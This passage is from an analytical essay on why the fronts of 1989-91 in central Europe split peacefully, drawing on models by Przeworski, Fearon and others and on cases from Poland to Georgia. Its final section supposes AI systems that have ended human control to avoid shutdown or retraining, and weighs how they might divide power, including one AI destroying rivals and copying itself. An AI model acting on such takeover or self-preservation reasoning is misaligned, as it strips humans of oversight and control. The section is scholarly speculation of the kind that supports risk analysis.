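Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner of each round takes 0.7 of the prize and the loser 0.3, each side wins half the time, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each side then expects an average of 0.5 per round, so all the later rounds together are worth 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 4.5 today, and accepting one defeat is worth 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8. Permanent control of the whole prize is worth 1 / 0.1 = 10, so fighting for it is worth 10q minus the losses from the fight, where q is the chance of victory. The loser does better by accepting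 defeat if those losses exceed 0.2 when q = 0.5, or 3.2 when q = 0.8.

| What the loser expects after this defeat | Value of accepting it | Cost of fighting that keeps the peace, if q = 0.5 | The same, if q = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins half of later elections; winner takes 0.7 | 4.8 | Above 0.2 | Above 3.2 |
| Wins half of later elections; winner takes 0.9 | 4.6 | Above 0.4 | Above 3.4 |
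| Wins one later election in five; winner takes 0.7 | 3.72 | Above 1.28 | Above 4.28 |
| Wins one later election in five; winner takes 0.9 | 2.44 | Above 2.56 | Above 5.56 |
| No more elections, but still gets 0.3 every round | 3 | Above 2 | Above 5 |
| No more elections, and gets nothing after this round | 0.3 | Above 4.7 | Above 7.7 |

Limits on the winner's share help permanent minorities most, because a faction that expects to win few elections cares a great deal whether that share is 0.7 or 0.9. A faction that expects to win half the time hardly cares.

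The last row is dangerous because a loser who expects no further election has almost nothing to gain by waiting, and only the prospect of a very damaging fight will deter it. A loser who expects prison has even less reason to wait. The loser can come to expect no further election even if the winner cancels nothing. Good Authority, a political science website, points out that if one party tries to overturn a result, the other may conclude that it will never get a fair chance again. The second party then has less reason to obey the rules, which confirms the first party's fears.

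The same arithmetic is less reassuring about winners. In the example, an incumbent whose term is ending can expect 5 from holding the next election. Cancelling it is worth 10q minus any losses from the attempt, and q is close to 1 against rivals who cannot resist. Those losses would then have to exceed about 5 to deter the incumbent. This matters because winners are the ones who carry out purges. The coin toss explains why Mazowiecki's side waited for another election much better than why a winner with a police force would allow one.

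### What voting adds

In this model, a coin toss would work as well as an election, which James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks is a serious flaw. His *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) restates the argument as a requirement that each party's chance of winning an election be close enough to its chance of winning a fight. Suppose the winner takes everything each term and fighting would destroy a fifth of all future benefits. If the sides are evenly matched in a fight, each side's chance of winning an election must be between 40 and 60 percent. If one side would win a fight 80 percent of the time, its chance of winning an election must be between 64 and 84 percent.

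But if an election is meant to match the odds of a fight, a weighted coin would do so more accurately. For parties that dislike risk, a fixed division of the spoils would be better still. Fearon calls elections a "bizarrely elaborate and ineffectual" way of randomising.

Przeworski had anticipated part of this. He argued that nobody can write a contract covering everything a government might decide, which a fixed division would require. Whoever decided the remaining questions could use that power to weaken the other side until the contract no longer protected it, so the parties let this power change hands. His argument is stronger for 1990 than for most times and places, because the new governments were about to sell thousands of state firms and no agreement could have settled in advance who would get each one.

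Each side also learns from a vote how strong it is. Przeworski argues that an election, unlike a coin toss, shows how many people would join a rebellion and what they would rebel against. After Mazowiecki came third, his supporters could hardly expect the country to rise up for them. Przeworski adds that once professionals do the fighting, votes reveal little about who would win.

Fearon's own explanation starts with citizens who can depose their ruler if enough of them protest, though each protester takes a loss. The ruler divides a fixed sum each period between herself and them. If everybody could see the whole division, the citizens could secure a share of up to δ, the discount factor. If δ were 0.9 and they secured that much, the ruler would keep 0.1 of the sum each period. Over time this would be worth 1 to her, the same as taking the whole sum once and losing power.

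In a large country, though, people see only their own share. Somebody who gets nothing cannot tell whether millions of others also got nothing, and the public may never hear of a small protest. Fearon shows that if small protests go unnoticed, any peaceful equilibrium is a dictatorship in which the ruler keeps everything. A known election date solves this problem. If the ruler cancels the vote, everybody learns of it at once and knows that everybody else has too. If she holds it, the count adds up people's private complaints, and if she loses but stays in office, everybody sees that too. People need only be ready to rebel, which demands much less of them than rebelling.

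This partly fills the gap in the coin-toss argument by giving a winner a reason to hold the next election even when the defeated party is weak. It is also plausible for countries where crowds had just helped to bring down governments. But the model assumes that all citizens want the ruler to keep the bargain, and in June 1990 the Romanian government brought in a crowd of its own supporters.

Fearon calls subtle fraud the potential Achilles' heel of his account. A ruler can buy a newspaper, pack an electoral commission and charge an opponent with a crime without any single step being enough to provoke mass protest. Viktor Orbán's conduct in Hungary after 2010 resembles this pattern, though he could still lose an election. The alleged secret operation against Kaczyński's party was also the kind of abuse that people would not discover just because elections were held on schedule. Outside observers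 can help. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election in which the incumbent did almost 6 percent worse, on average, at polling stations with monitors.

### The trouble with even matches

*When is Democracy an Equilibrium?* (Chacón, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) argues that peace can be less safe when both sides have a good chance of winning elections, contrary to most of the reasoning above, because a party with many voters usually has many potential fighters as well. Suppose, in the invented example, that a faction is as likely to win a fight as an election. A faction that wins one time in five values accepting defeat at 3.72 and fighting at 2 at most, so it stays peaceful even if fighting does it no harm. Evenly matched factions value accepting defeat at 4.8 and fighting at up to 5, so they stay peaceful only if fighting would do them some harm. In a lopsided contest, the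 danger comes from the stronger side on the rare occasions when it loses.

The evidence is from Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought each other in La Violencia. Between 1946 and 1950, the fighting was more intense in municipalities where the two parties had similar support.

Bulgaria's election of October 1991 was very close, and nobody fought. This does not refute the Colombian finding, because both parties in Colombia formed local militias and guerrilla groups, while the Bulgarian parties had none. Chacón and colleagues also find that if fighting would do enough damage, both parties prefer elections however their support is divided.

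### Rules that made losing cheaper

A constitution can reduce what the winner takes, improve the loser's chances next time or shorten the wait for another chance. Under proportional voting, a party with a fifth of the vote gets roughly a fifth of the seats, while a winner-take-all system might give it none. Minimum vote thresholds, however, can leave small parties without seats even under proportional voting. Parliamentary government lets a defeated faction return to power before the term ends, by joining a coalition or helping to vote a cabinet out.

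| Country | First competitive elections | Later changes | Who chose the president |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | Majority voting for the contested seats, 1989 | Proportional in 1991; thresholds of 5 percent for parties and 8 percent for coalitions in 1993 | Parliament in 1989, voters from 1990 |
| Czechoslovakia | Proportional, 1990, with a 5 percent threshold (3 percent for the Slovak parliament) | Higher thresholds for alliances in 1992 | Parliament |
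| Hungary | Mixed, 1990 | | Parliament |
| Bulgaria | Mixed, 1990 | Proportional in 1991, with a 4 percent threshold | The assembly, in 1990 |
| Romania | Proportional, 1990 | | Voters |

The most surprising choice was in Czechoslovakia, where the two fronts did not push for single-member districts, though they could have done so and routed the communists. Birch, Millard and colleagues report in *The Czech and Slovak Republics* that the fronts had almost 30 percent in the polls in January 1990, three times as much as anybody else. When an American political scientist advised them to push for such districts, Petr Pithart, later the Czech prime minister, replied, "We do not want to replace one dominant political force with another."

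Some of their reasons were self-interested. The fronts needed other parties' consent at the round table and did not want sole blame for the economic hardship ahead. Some strategists doubted that good national polls would lead to local victories. Havel accepted proportional voting reluctantly and later counted it among his mistakes. Still, Birch and colleagues conclude that self-interest was only part of the motive, and the fronts did give up a real opportunity.

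Parties elsewhere seem to have been more self-interested. Benoit and Schiemann, in *Institutional choice in new democracies*, found that Hungary's parties in 1989 generally backed whichever electoral rule promised them the most seats, as long as it did not wreck the talks. Benoit and Hayden (2004), in *Institutional change and persistence*, explain Poland's repeated changes to its electoral law in the same way. Kaminski (2002), in *Do Parties Benefit from Electoral Manipulation?*, concludes that the Polish parties gained little from their efforts, and that the changes helped the former communists return to power.

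*Teorie společenské volby a volební design 1989 a 1990*, a Czech-language study, argues that politicians in central Europe did not know how many votes they would get, so they chose the electoral system whose worst outcome was least bad for them. This usually meant proportional results. According to research by Nina Barzachka, which Glaurdić and Muharemović (2023) describe in *Rokkan Rules?*, the Bulgarian Socialists had a different reason. They expected to win and accepted a "tactical loss" of seats so that their victory would look legitimate.

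None of these accounts describes politicians designing rules to stop former allies from jailing one another. If the rules had that effect, it was mostly a by-product.

The protection was also incomplete. In the 1990 and 1992 elections to the Czech parliament, about 19 percent of votes went to parties that won no seats. In 1992 these included the votes for the Civic Movement, whose leaders had helped choose the system. The 1992 law also required alliances of two or three parties to win 7 percent and larger ones 10 percent, so small factions gained less by joining forces. But Klaus's party, which had won the quarrel inside Civic Forum, could not rewrite the rules for the next election. It wanted French-style run-off elections, and later a counting formula that favours large parties, but the 15 small parties in the federal parliament refused both.

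The short term of the 1990 parliament may have helped as much as the voting system. Czechs and Slovaks had elected it for only two years, so the losers of early 1991 had about sixteen months to wait for the next election. If each year's delay reduces the value of a prize by a tenth, winning an election two years away is worth 81 percent of winning one now, and winning one four years away is worth 66 percent.

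Broader evidence supports parliamentary government. In the data Przeworski used in 1999, parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years and presidential ones 21. Presidents who ran again won two times out of three, which gives their opponents less reason to wait for the next election. Democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. Romania's Front had a majority that large in June 1990, as well as a popularly elected president. But Polish voters also elected their president, and nothing similar followed. How much a president can take from the losers probably matters more than how he is chosen.

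Written guarantees give a losing faction only limited protection. Fearon and Francois (2021) argue that constitutional vetoes protect an old elite that allows elections only if it also has sources of income that the opposition cannot seize by changing the law. They study outgoing autocrats, but former allies face a similar problem. Hungary's two-thirds rule protected the smaller parties for twenty years, until Fidesz won enough seats in 2010 to meet it. It lasted longer than most such arrangements do. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of all democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years.

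An electoral system also cannot keep the peace if other conditions are missing. Glaurdić and Muharemović show that in Yugoslavia, the communists of Serbia chose majority voting, those of Bosnia chose proportional voting and those of Croatia chose a two-round system on the French model. War still followed in Croatia and Bosnia, and politicians who had come to power in these elections helped cause it.

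### How well the theory fits

Vladimír Mečiar fits Przeworski's reasoning closely, because he could expect to win back the Slovak premiership at the next election. It is harder to explain why the people who had dismissed him accepted that election. Public Against Violence was far behind in the polls and belonged to the governing coalition, so by Przeworski's reasoning it had every motive to avoid a vote. It went ahead anyway, as did the Czech Civic Movement, even though the latter controlled armed ministries, and neither party ever governed again.

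Part of the answer may be that the theory treats parties as the players, but politicians can change parties, as Miloš Zeman did. For many of the others, defeat meant going back to writing, teaching or the theatre, a small loss compared with what Przeworski's communist reformer had feared. They also probably could not have ordered soldiers to keep them in office. When q is close to zero, a loser submits even if it expects never to win again. So we cannot conclude that a faction accepted defeat because it hoped to win the next election.

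Wealth is another possible explanation. Przeworski reported in 1999 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with income per head above $6,055 in 1985 dollars. In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), he argues that parties in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. Wealth does little to explain the contrast between these cases, because Bulgaria was poor and in a severe economic crisis when its front divided peacefully.

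In Romania, the losers of the May 1990 election did not start the violence that June. The government had just won by a huge margin and had no electoral need to wreck its opponents' offices, so the hope of future victories did not restrain it. The theory better fits the Front's split in 1992, when both factions could hope to gain something from the next election.

Elections failed most completely in Georgia. The communists who lost the 1990 election accepted defeat, as Przeworski would expect. The trouble came from Ioseliani and Kitovani, who had not lost it. Ioseliani's allies had boycotted the election, so they had never agreed to be bound by the result, and Kitovani had been on the winning side.

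Georgia also fails Fearon's condition about the odds of winning an election and the odds of winning a fight. Gamsakhurdia would have been the overwhelming favourite in another election but had only even odds in a fight, so his opponents could expect far more from fighting than from campaigning. Chacón and colleagues assume that votes and fighting strength go together, but this assumption failed in Georgia because a few thousand armed men mattered more than a million voters did.

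In a later version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), Fearon considers a ruling faction that controls the army and may prefer to fight after losing an election. The winners could promise to compensate the faction, but it has no reason to believe they would keep that promise once it had given up its weapons. Fearon's remedy is a party system in which today's losers may win later. Kitovani had soldiers but no party with a realistic chance of winning, so another election offered him little.

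## Armed force and outside powers: who could have enforced a purge, and who discouraged one

Tengiz Kitovani could fight Georgia's president because his guardsmen were loyal to him rather than to the state. A politician in Warsaw or Prague who wanted to jail former allies would have needed policemen to make the arrests and soldiers to stand by while they did. In 1990 most senior policemen and soldiers had risen under the communists and owed little to any faction of the opposition.

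### Who commanded the army and the police

In Poland, communists kept control of the defence and interior ministries. Wałęsa had assured General Jaruzelski that they would, to secure the premiership for Mazowiecki, according to Country Studies' *The Mazowiecki Government*. General Florian Siwicki remained defence minister and General Czesław Kiszczak remained interior minister. The constitution also gave the president the highest authority over defence and security, as the Los Angeles Times' *A Turbulent Initiation for Mazowiecki Amid Political, Religious Controversies* reported.

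Jaruzelski promised Mazowiecki the support of the army and police, but he was not fully sure of the army himself. A party source told the Los Angeles Times that Jaruzelski faced "apathy and almost a revolt" in the army because the old commanders had not kept up with political change (*Polish President Reportedly Replaces Hard-Line Generals With Reformers*).

Siwicki and Kiszczak left the government in July 1990, less than two weeks after the 63 had walked out of the Citizens' Committee. Until then, either side would have needed Kiszczak's help to use the police against the other, and his ministry had interned both Wałęsa and Mazowiecki under martial law. Kiszczak's successor, Krzysztof Kozłowski, was a Catholic journalist close to Mazowiecki, so Mazowiecki's camp ran the interior ministry during the presidential election that it lost.

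| Front and time of division | Who commanded the army | Who commanded the police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungary, September 1989 | The communist government | The communist government |
| Poland, May to July 1990 | General Siwicki, under President Jaruzelski | General Kiszczak |
| Czech republic, October 1990 to February 1991 | Luboš Dobrovský, a former dissident on the side of Klaus's opponents | Klaus's opponents in the Czech ministry; Ján Langoš of Public Against Violence in the federal one |
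| Slovakia, March to April 1991 | Dobrovský, at the federal ministry | Ladislav Pittner, a Christian Democrat |
| Bulgaria, May to July 1991 | General Yordan Mutafchiev, a career officer | Hristo Danov, a lawyer from neither camp |

In Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria, no faction of the front could give the police orders when the argument was at its worst. This explanation doesn't work for Czechoslovakia, where politicians on one side of each quarrel did run the police. But a minister depends on his officers to carry out his orders. Until October 1990 the federal defence minister was Miroslav Vacek, a general who had been chief of staff under the communists, and Dobrovský, who succeeded him, took over the same officer corps. Those officers had little reason to break the law for a former dissident. Nobody ordered them to, so we don't know what they would have done.

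The Romanian leaders who called in the miners, by contrast, governed through people they knew from their own careers in the Communist Party.

### Vetting the secret police

Czechoslovakia dissolved its secret police, the StB, in February 1990, months before Civic Forum began to divide. Hungary's domestic secret service kept spying on the opposition after the September 1989 agreement, which the Free Democrats and Fidesz exposed in January 1990. The interior minister then resigned, and the government dissolved the service.

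Poland's secret police, the SB, had 24,308 officers in 1989. In the summer of 1990 the government dismissed all of them and let those under 55 apply to join a new service, the State Protection Office. *Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies* (Nalepa and Piotrowska 2024) reports that 14,034 officers went through vetting and 10,439, or 74 percent, passed. The new service had only about 5,000 vacancies, so passing did not guarantee a job.

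Forty-nine regional commissions did the vetting. Each included members of parliament, the new local police chief, a representative of the new service and a trusted local activist. They had a few weeks and little guidance, and their results varied widely. The commission in Gdańsk, where the communists had been especially repressive, passed more than 90 percent of applicants. In Nowy Sącz, where there had been hardly any dissident activity, the commission rejected almost 70 percent without interviewing anyone.

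Nalepa and Piotrowska explain these differences with a model in which revenge plays no part. A commission wants officers who are both competent and politically moderate. Call their share of the old force p, the cost of training a replacement t and the cost of reading the files s. If a good officer is worth 1 and any other officer 0, the commission can expect:

Dismissing everyone: 1 − t

Vetting each officer: 1 − (1 − p)t − s

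Keeping everyone: p

Suppose that t is 0.5 and s is 0.1.

| Share of good officers (p) | Dismiss everyone | Vet each officer | Keep everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Careful vetting is worthwhile only when a force includes both officers who should stay and officers who should go. In Poland, rebuilding the service's skills would have taken an estimated eight to ten years, which was a strong reason to keep some of the old officers.

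To illustrate their model, Nalepa and Piotrowska compared neighbouring regions with similar population density and similar scores on a measure of officers' competence. The Tarnów commission spent 19 days on 139 applications and rejected 39 percent. In Rzeszów, where the secret police had been more repressive, the commission spent three days on 206 applications and rejected 54 percent. The Rzeszów officers had been ready to help the interior ministry annul the 1989 election and reimpose martial law, and had drawn up lists of people to arrest. The comparison fits the model, but Nalepa and Piotrowska examined only two such pairs, and they judged officers' extremism from court sentences under martial law.

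With 49 mixed commissions at work, neither Wałęsa nor Mazowiecki could easily have filled the new service with his own supporters. But keeping experienced officers was risky, because some allegedly took part in the later operation against Kaczyński's party.

### The price of having no army

A front that wins without fighting has no troops to purge its allies or to defend itself if the old regime tries to return. Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, studied 123 successful revolutions since 1900 and looked for attempts to restore the old regime by a coup, invasion, rebellion or uprising within ten years. There were 98 attempts, against 65 of the revolutions, and 22 of the attempts succeeded.

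The old regime returned in 5 of 63 cases (8 percent) where the new rulers had their own armed organisation, and in 17 of 60 (28 percent) where they had none. Having such a force barely affected whether anyone attempted a counterrevolution, but it lowered the chance that an attempt would succeed by about 26 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as national income and foreign sponsorship. Clarke warns that whatever leads a movement to take up arms may also affect its later survival, and the estimates of success are based on only about 60 revolutions.

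No front of 1989 is among the 22 that fell. The successor parties' election victories do not count as counterrevolutions, because Clarke includes only attempts made outside legal channels. Still, the arrest lists in Rzeszów suggest that some officers would have taken part in a counterrevolution if their superiors had ordered one.

Clarke's comparison of two Cuban revolutions is more relevant to how revolutionaries treat their allies. In 1933 a mostly unarmed movement brought down President Gerardo Machado but left his army almost intact. The new government lasted about a hundred days before the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, removed it. In 1959 Fidel Castro came to power with a loyal rebel army, which defeated several attempts to restore the old regime, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs. But the army also meant that Castro could do without his allies. In his first year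 he replaced three-quarters of the cabinet, narrowed the government to his core supporters, and absorbed or broke up rival revolutionary militias.

The 1933 case also shows that a government without an army of its own can still fight former allies. When moderates who had opposed Machado rebelled that November, the government called on Batista's soldiers to put them down. An inherited army can serve one faction if its commander sees an advantage in doing so. The Polish generals, by contrast, were losing influence in 1990 and had little to gain from choosing between Wałęsa and Mazowiecki.

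Clarke suggests that unarmed revolutionaries may best protect themselves by remaining able to call crowds back into the streets. They may also need allies among the old elite, though such alliances are risky. On the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*, Clarke discussed the danger of "collusive power sharing", in which pacts made after a revolution limit political competition. Wałęsa's supporters made a similar complaint about the round table deal.

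### Two mutinies in 1993

The Baltic states did have new volunteer forces, and in the summer of 1993 units in Lithuania and Estonia disobeyed their governments. Lithuania's volunteer force began to form in January 1991, when Soviet troops attacked civilians in Vilnius, and for a time it served as a makeshift army. Most of the volunteers sympathised with Vytautas Landsbergis, who led the right wing of the former front, Sąjūdis. After the former communists won the elections of 1992 and 1993, the defence minister, Audrius Butkevičius, began to disarm part of the force and dismiss some of the men. He had served in the Sąjūdis governments but had since fallen out with Landsbergis.

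At the end of July 1993, about 140 volunteers mutinied and took their weapons into a forest near Kaunas. *Litwa 1993* (Buchowski 2021) traces the mutiny to poor conditions and a local commander, Jonas Maskvytis, who faced prosecution after a dispute with criminals and the police. Most of the men who followed him were teenagers. Once the press took an interest, Maskvytis said he had refused to swear loyalty to Algirdas Brazauskas, a president from the former communist party, and hinted at a plan to kill Brazauskas and bring down the government. Maskvytis also sent messengers to right-wing politicians, some of whom avoided condemning him.

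Butkevičius wanted to use force, but the president and the majority in parliament preferred to negotiate. In late September representatives of parliament persuaded the volunteers to return to barracks. In exchange, those who had broken no other law would not face charges for the mutiny. Parliament had made this promise publicly, and the Lithuanian opposition would have protested loudly if the government had broken it. Kitovani had no comparable offer that he could trust.

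The mutiny qualifies the earlier contrast between Lithuania and Georgia, because Lithuania did have armed men who favoured one political camp. But no leading politician took command of them. Landsbergis had accepted his side's election defeat the year before, and he blamed the mutiny on Russian secret services. The Baltic Times' *Civilian control or civil war?* describes the later bombing of a railway bridge and the murder of a security agent who was investigating it. People still dispute who was responsible.

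Estonia's government ordered a volunteer infantry company to Paldiski, a closed town where many Russian troops remained. The company refused and went to Pullapää, on the west coast, where it seemed ready for an armed stand-off. ERR News' *20 Years Ago* (2013) reports that the crisis ended in high-level resignations, arrests and one shoot-out that autumn, in which nobody died. The Estonian journalist Ainar Ruussaar called his country's luck "mystifying". This was more a dispute over orders than a fight between former allies, but it shows how little control a new state could have over its volunteers.

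### What Moscow and the West did, and when

An external anchor is a foreign state or organisation whose rewards or threats discourage violence among domestic rivals. These could restrain politicians in 1990 only if the politicians could already see them by then.

| Date | Outside event | What was happening inside the fronts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1989 | The European Community sets up an aid programme for Poland and Hungary | Hungary's opposition has already divided |
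| July 1990 | Western donors extend aid to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria but leave out Romania | Solidarity's Citizens' Committee has just split |
| November 1990 | Hungary joins the Council of Europe | Wałęsa and Mazowiecki compete for the presidency |
| 21 February 1991 | Czechoslovakia joins the Council of Europe | Civic Forum divides two days later |
| June 1991 | The last Soviet troops leave Hungary and Czechoslovakia | The Bulgarian front is splitting |
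| November 1991 | Poland joins the Council of Europe | Poland has just held its first fully free parliamentary election |
| December 1991 | Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia sign association agreements with the Community | Fighting begins in Tbilisi |
| June 1993 | The Community sets political conditions for new members | The Lithuanian mutiny begins the next month |

The Soviet decision not to intervene came first and mattered in every case. The Hungarian communists who broke up the Smallholders after 1945 had the backing of a Soviet army. In 1990 no faction could ask Moscow for help against its rivals, so anyone planning a purge would have had to rely on domestic forces. Moscow was less restrained inside the Soviet Union, where the army killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius in January 1991. But Moscow was divided over the attack. According to a history published by NATO, Boris Yeltsin,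 who led the Russian republic, condemned it and signed a joint statement with the Baltic leaders.

The presence of Soviet troops explains little by itself about why the fronts divided peacefully. Troops stayed in Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia while the fronts divided, and politicians may have feared giving them a reason to interfere. But Bulgaria had no Soviet garrison and its front also divided peacefully, while Georgia had many Soviet troops and a civil war. Lithuania provides the best evidence that fear of Moscow could calm a domestic quarrel. Russia halted its troop withdrawal in August 1993, during the mutiny, and completed most of it only after Brazauskas spoke to Yeltsin by phone. After Yeltsin's forces stormed the Russian parliament that October, Lithuania's rival parties agreed to seek NATO membership together.

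Debt to the West gave some governments a reason to avoid a scandal. In *Varieties of Post-Totalitarian Regimes*, Linz and Stepan count Hungary and Poland among the most indebted countries in the world, so both needed their creditors' goodwill. The Czechoslovak communists had borrowed almost nothing from the West. Yet Klaus and his opponents felt no freer to attack one another than the Poles did, so fear of creditors does not seem to explain why the fronts divided peacefully.

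Donors were willing to punish violence. After the miners' attack in Romania in June 1990, they left the country out of the expanded aid programme until January 1991. The threat of exclusion had not prevented the attack, but the punishment may have encouraged Iliescu and Roman to divide their party peacefully in 1992.

The Council of Europe, which promotes democracy and human rights, could quickly reward a new government with membership. This brought little money but gave the government international recognition as a democracy. Hungary joined about six months after its new government took office, while Poland had to wait for a fully free parliamentary election. Lithuania joined in May 1993 under the former communists, who badly needed that recognition because many people in the West distrusted them.

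Membership of the European Community was much further away. In 1990 the Community had promised it to nobody, and it did not publish its political conditions until June 1993. Politicians could still guess that a country that jailed opposition leaders would not get in. In the earlier invented example, a faction can expect 80 from attacking its former ally and 50 from sharing power, so an outside reward must be worth more than 30 to change its choice. Suppose that membership is ten years away, has an even chance of happening, and would be ruled out by a purge. If each year's delay reduces its value by a tenth, membership would have to be worth about 172, far more than sole control of the state. A guaranteed reward one year away would need to be worth only about 33.

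The expectation of joining the Community was therefore probably too weak to stop a determined faction in 1990 or 1991, but aid and Council of Europe membership were near enough to affect behaviour. Europe could also influence politicians through their voters, as Mazowiecki's campaign assumed in its advertisements. Published conditions did not guarantee good behaviour. The European Commission judged in 1997 that Mečiar's Slovakia did not meet them, but he stayed in office until Slovak voters removed him the following year.

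### East Germany: the state disappears

In East Germany, the outside power was West Germany, and it took over the country. New Forum and its allies had wanted to reform the East German state, but after the Berlin Wall opened, many of the people on the streets wanted to join West Germany. Democratic Awakening, another opposition group, split over unification in December 1989. It belonged to the conservative alliance that won 48 percent of the vote on 18 March 1990 by campaigning for rapid unification. Alliance 90, the list that included New Forum, won 2.9 percent.

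Rainer Eppelmann, a pacifist pastor from Democratic Awakening, became minister for disarmament and defence. He commanded the army for less than six months. West Germany's currency replaced East Germany's in July. On 3 October the East German state ceased to exist, and West German law, courts and commanders took over.

A faction that seized power in the spring of 1990 could have kept it for only a few months, and would then have faced West German judges. In the example's terms, unification made the prize of 100 almost worthless. But we can learn little from East Germany about how well weaker anchors worked elsewhere, because no other country could join a rich neighbour that spoke its language. New Forum was also so weak after the election that nobody had much reason to purge it. Linz and Stepan left East Germany out of their comparison because the country no longer existed.

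### Nonviolence and the absence of war

Many leaders of these movements had rejected violence long before they had any power. Havel argued in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978) that a future won by violence might be worse than the present. Michnik wrote from prison in 1985 that people who stormed the existing Bastilles might build new ones. Polish writers called Solidarity's approach a "self-limiting revolution" because it tried to change society without seizing the state, partly from fear of a Soviet invasion. One Polish reformer quoted by Nalepa and Piotrowska thought it essential to "abandon any desire for revenge", because revenge would eventually consume the former opposition.

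These convictions probably affected how Havel and Michnik treated their rivals. They explain less about Klaus and Mečiar, who had not been leading dissidents, or about Bulgaria, which had hardly any dissident movement. Gamsakhurdia's treatment of his opponents in Georgia also shows that a dissident past did not guarantee restraint. Nonviolence may have mattered more because it left the movements without armed units. Solidarity survived martial law without forming guerrilla units, so it had no commanders with armed followers when it divided.

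The absence of war may also explain why the fronts divided without violent purges. The Jacobins purged the Girondins in 1793 while France was fighting most of its neighbours, and Iran's rulers crushed their former left-wing allies after Iraq had invaded. War gives a government emergency powers and makes rivals look like traitors. The governments of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria faced neither a war nor an armed attempt to restore the old regime. They were fortunate, but not unusually so, since 58 of the 123 revolutions Clarke studied never faced an attempted counterrevolution.

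Outside danger does not always lead to a purge, however. Lithuania suffered a Soviet economic blockade and an armed attack, yet the former allies in its opposition front still settled their differences in elections. Peace does not prevent violence either, since Romania was not at war when its government called in the miners.

| Case | Armed men loyal to one political camp | Dissident movement before 1989 | War or armed attack during or after the change of power | Strong Western incentives in 1990–1991 | Division |
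| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | No | Very strong | No | Yes | Peaceful |
| Hungary | No | Moderate | No | Yes | Peaceful |
| Czechoslovakia | No | Small but influential | No | Yes | Peaceful |
| Bulgaria | No | Very weak | No | Some | Peaceful |
| Lithuania | Volunteers, without a political commander | Moderate | Yes | Few until late 1991 | Peaceful |
| Romania | Miners, at the government's call | Very weak | Yes | Some, withdrawn after the violence | Violent |
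| Georgia | Yes | Moderate | Yes | Almost none | Violent |

The causes are hard to separate because the favourable conditions mostly occurred together. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had all of them, and Georgia had almost none. Even if each of the four conditions is treated as simply present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations and only seven countries to compare. Bulgaria's case suggests that a strong dissident movement was not necessary, and Lithuania's suggests that a country could avoid a purge despite an armed attack. But each conclusion depends on a single country that may have been lucky.

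The conditions also affected one another. Moscow's restraint let unarmed movements win, and movements that won without fighting had no militias. Countries without militias were easier for Western governments to help, and that help made a counterrevolution less attractive. Separating the effects of these conditions would be hard even in a statistical study of many more countries. The most useful comparison would be a front with rival armed factions and a firm promise of early membership in the European Community, but no such front existed in 1990.

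## Whether AI systems that had ended human control could divide power peacefully

Suppose that several AI systems, built by different companies and governments, have different aims and share only an interest in stopping humans from switching them off, retraining them or giving them orders. If they worked together and succeeded, they would be a negative coalition that had just won, as Civic Forum was in 1990, and each would have to decide what to do about the others.

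AI systems have never ended human control, so the evidence consists of arguments, simple models and historical analogies. Most writers on the subject ask whether AIs would turn on humans at all, and they take their examples from slave revolts, colonial conquest and trade. They do not discuss 1989, so any comparison with Warsaw or Prague goes beyond what they claim.

The AIs might spare one another without sparing humans, since victors can keep order among themselves while taking everything from the people they defeated. In central Europe, the victors spared both one another and the people they had defeated. In Poland, for example, Wałęsa and Mazowiecki left each other and the communists free.

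### Why an AI might leave its rivals' property alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that earn wages and own property would be reluctant to rob anyone, including humans. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He treats secure property as a focal point, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to. Such a rule can hold even if the parties dislike each other or are not equally strong.

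Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars' worth of property, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't seize this property mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards, and people who expect to lose what they produce stop working and investing. His historical example is Soviet Russia from 1918 to 1921, where the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and seized peasants' crops. In AXRP's *48* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse.

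Assadi then imagined weak, middling and strong AIs in place of the states. If the strong ones took everything from humans because humans no longer produced anything useful, the weak ones would realise that they too would one day be obsolete. Even an AI that expected always to be the strongest might hold back, because the weaker systems it employed could stop working or demand more pay. Filan objected that a strong AI could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of itself on their computers. Assadi answered that a threatened system could wreck its own hardware first. He added that small, cheap systems might always be best for simple repetitive work, so a strong AI that destroyed them would only have to build them again. The first answer depends on how hard it will be to break valuable computers, which neither man claimed to know.

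In the repeated-election model, losers accept defeat because they hope to win later, but the model poorly explains why a strong winner would spare a weak loser. Assadi's argument helps explain this restraint, since in it winners hold back because they expect to lose later.

But Assadi is explaining why AIs would not start a revolution, and in this scenario they have already won one. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to refrain. With 100 such AIs acting independently, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one would seize it. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible but thought the AIs might police one another to prevent it.

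Whether the AIs could divide power peacefully would therefore depend a great deal on how they had won it. In Poland and Hungary the fronts came to power through negotiations and elections, which strengthened the rules that protected the losers of the next quarrel. AIs that had gained control gradually, by earning and buying, would be in a similar position. But if they had seized it, each would know that all its allies were willing to break a rule when they stood to gain from it.

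Assadi names three circumstances in which his argument fails.

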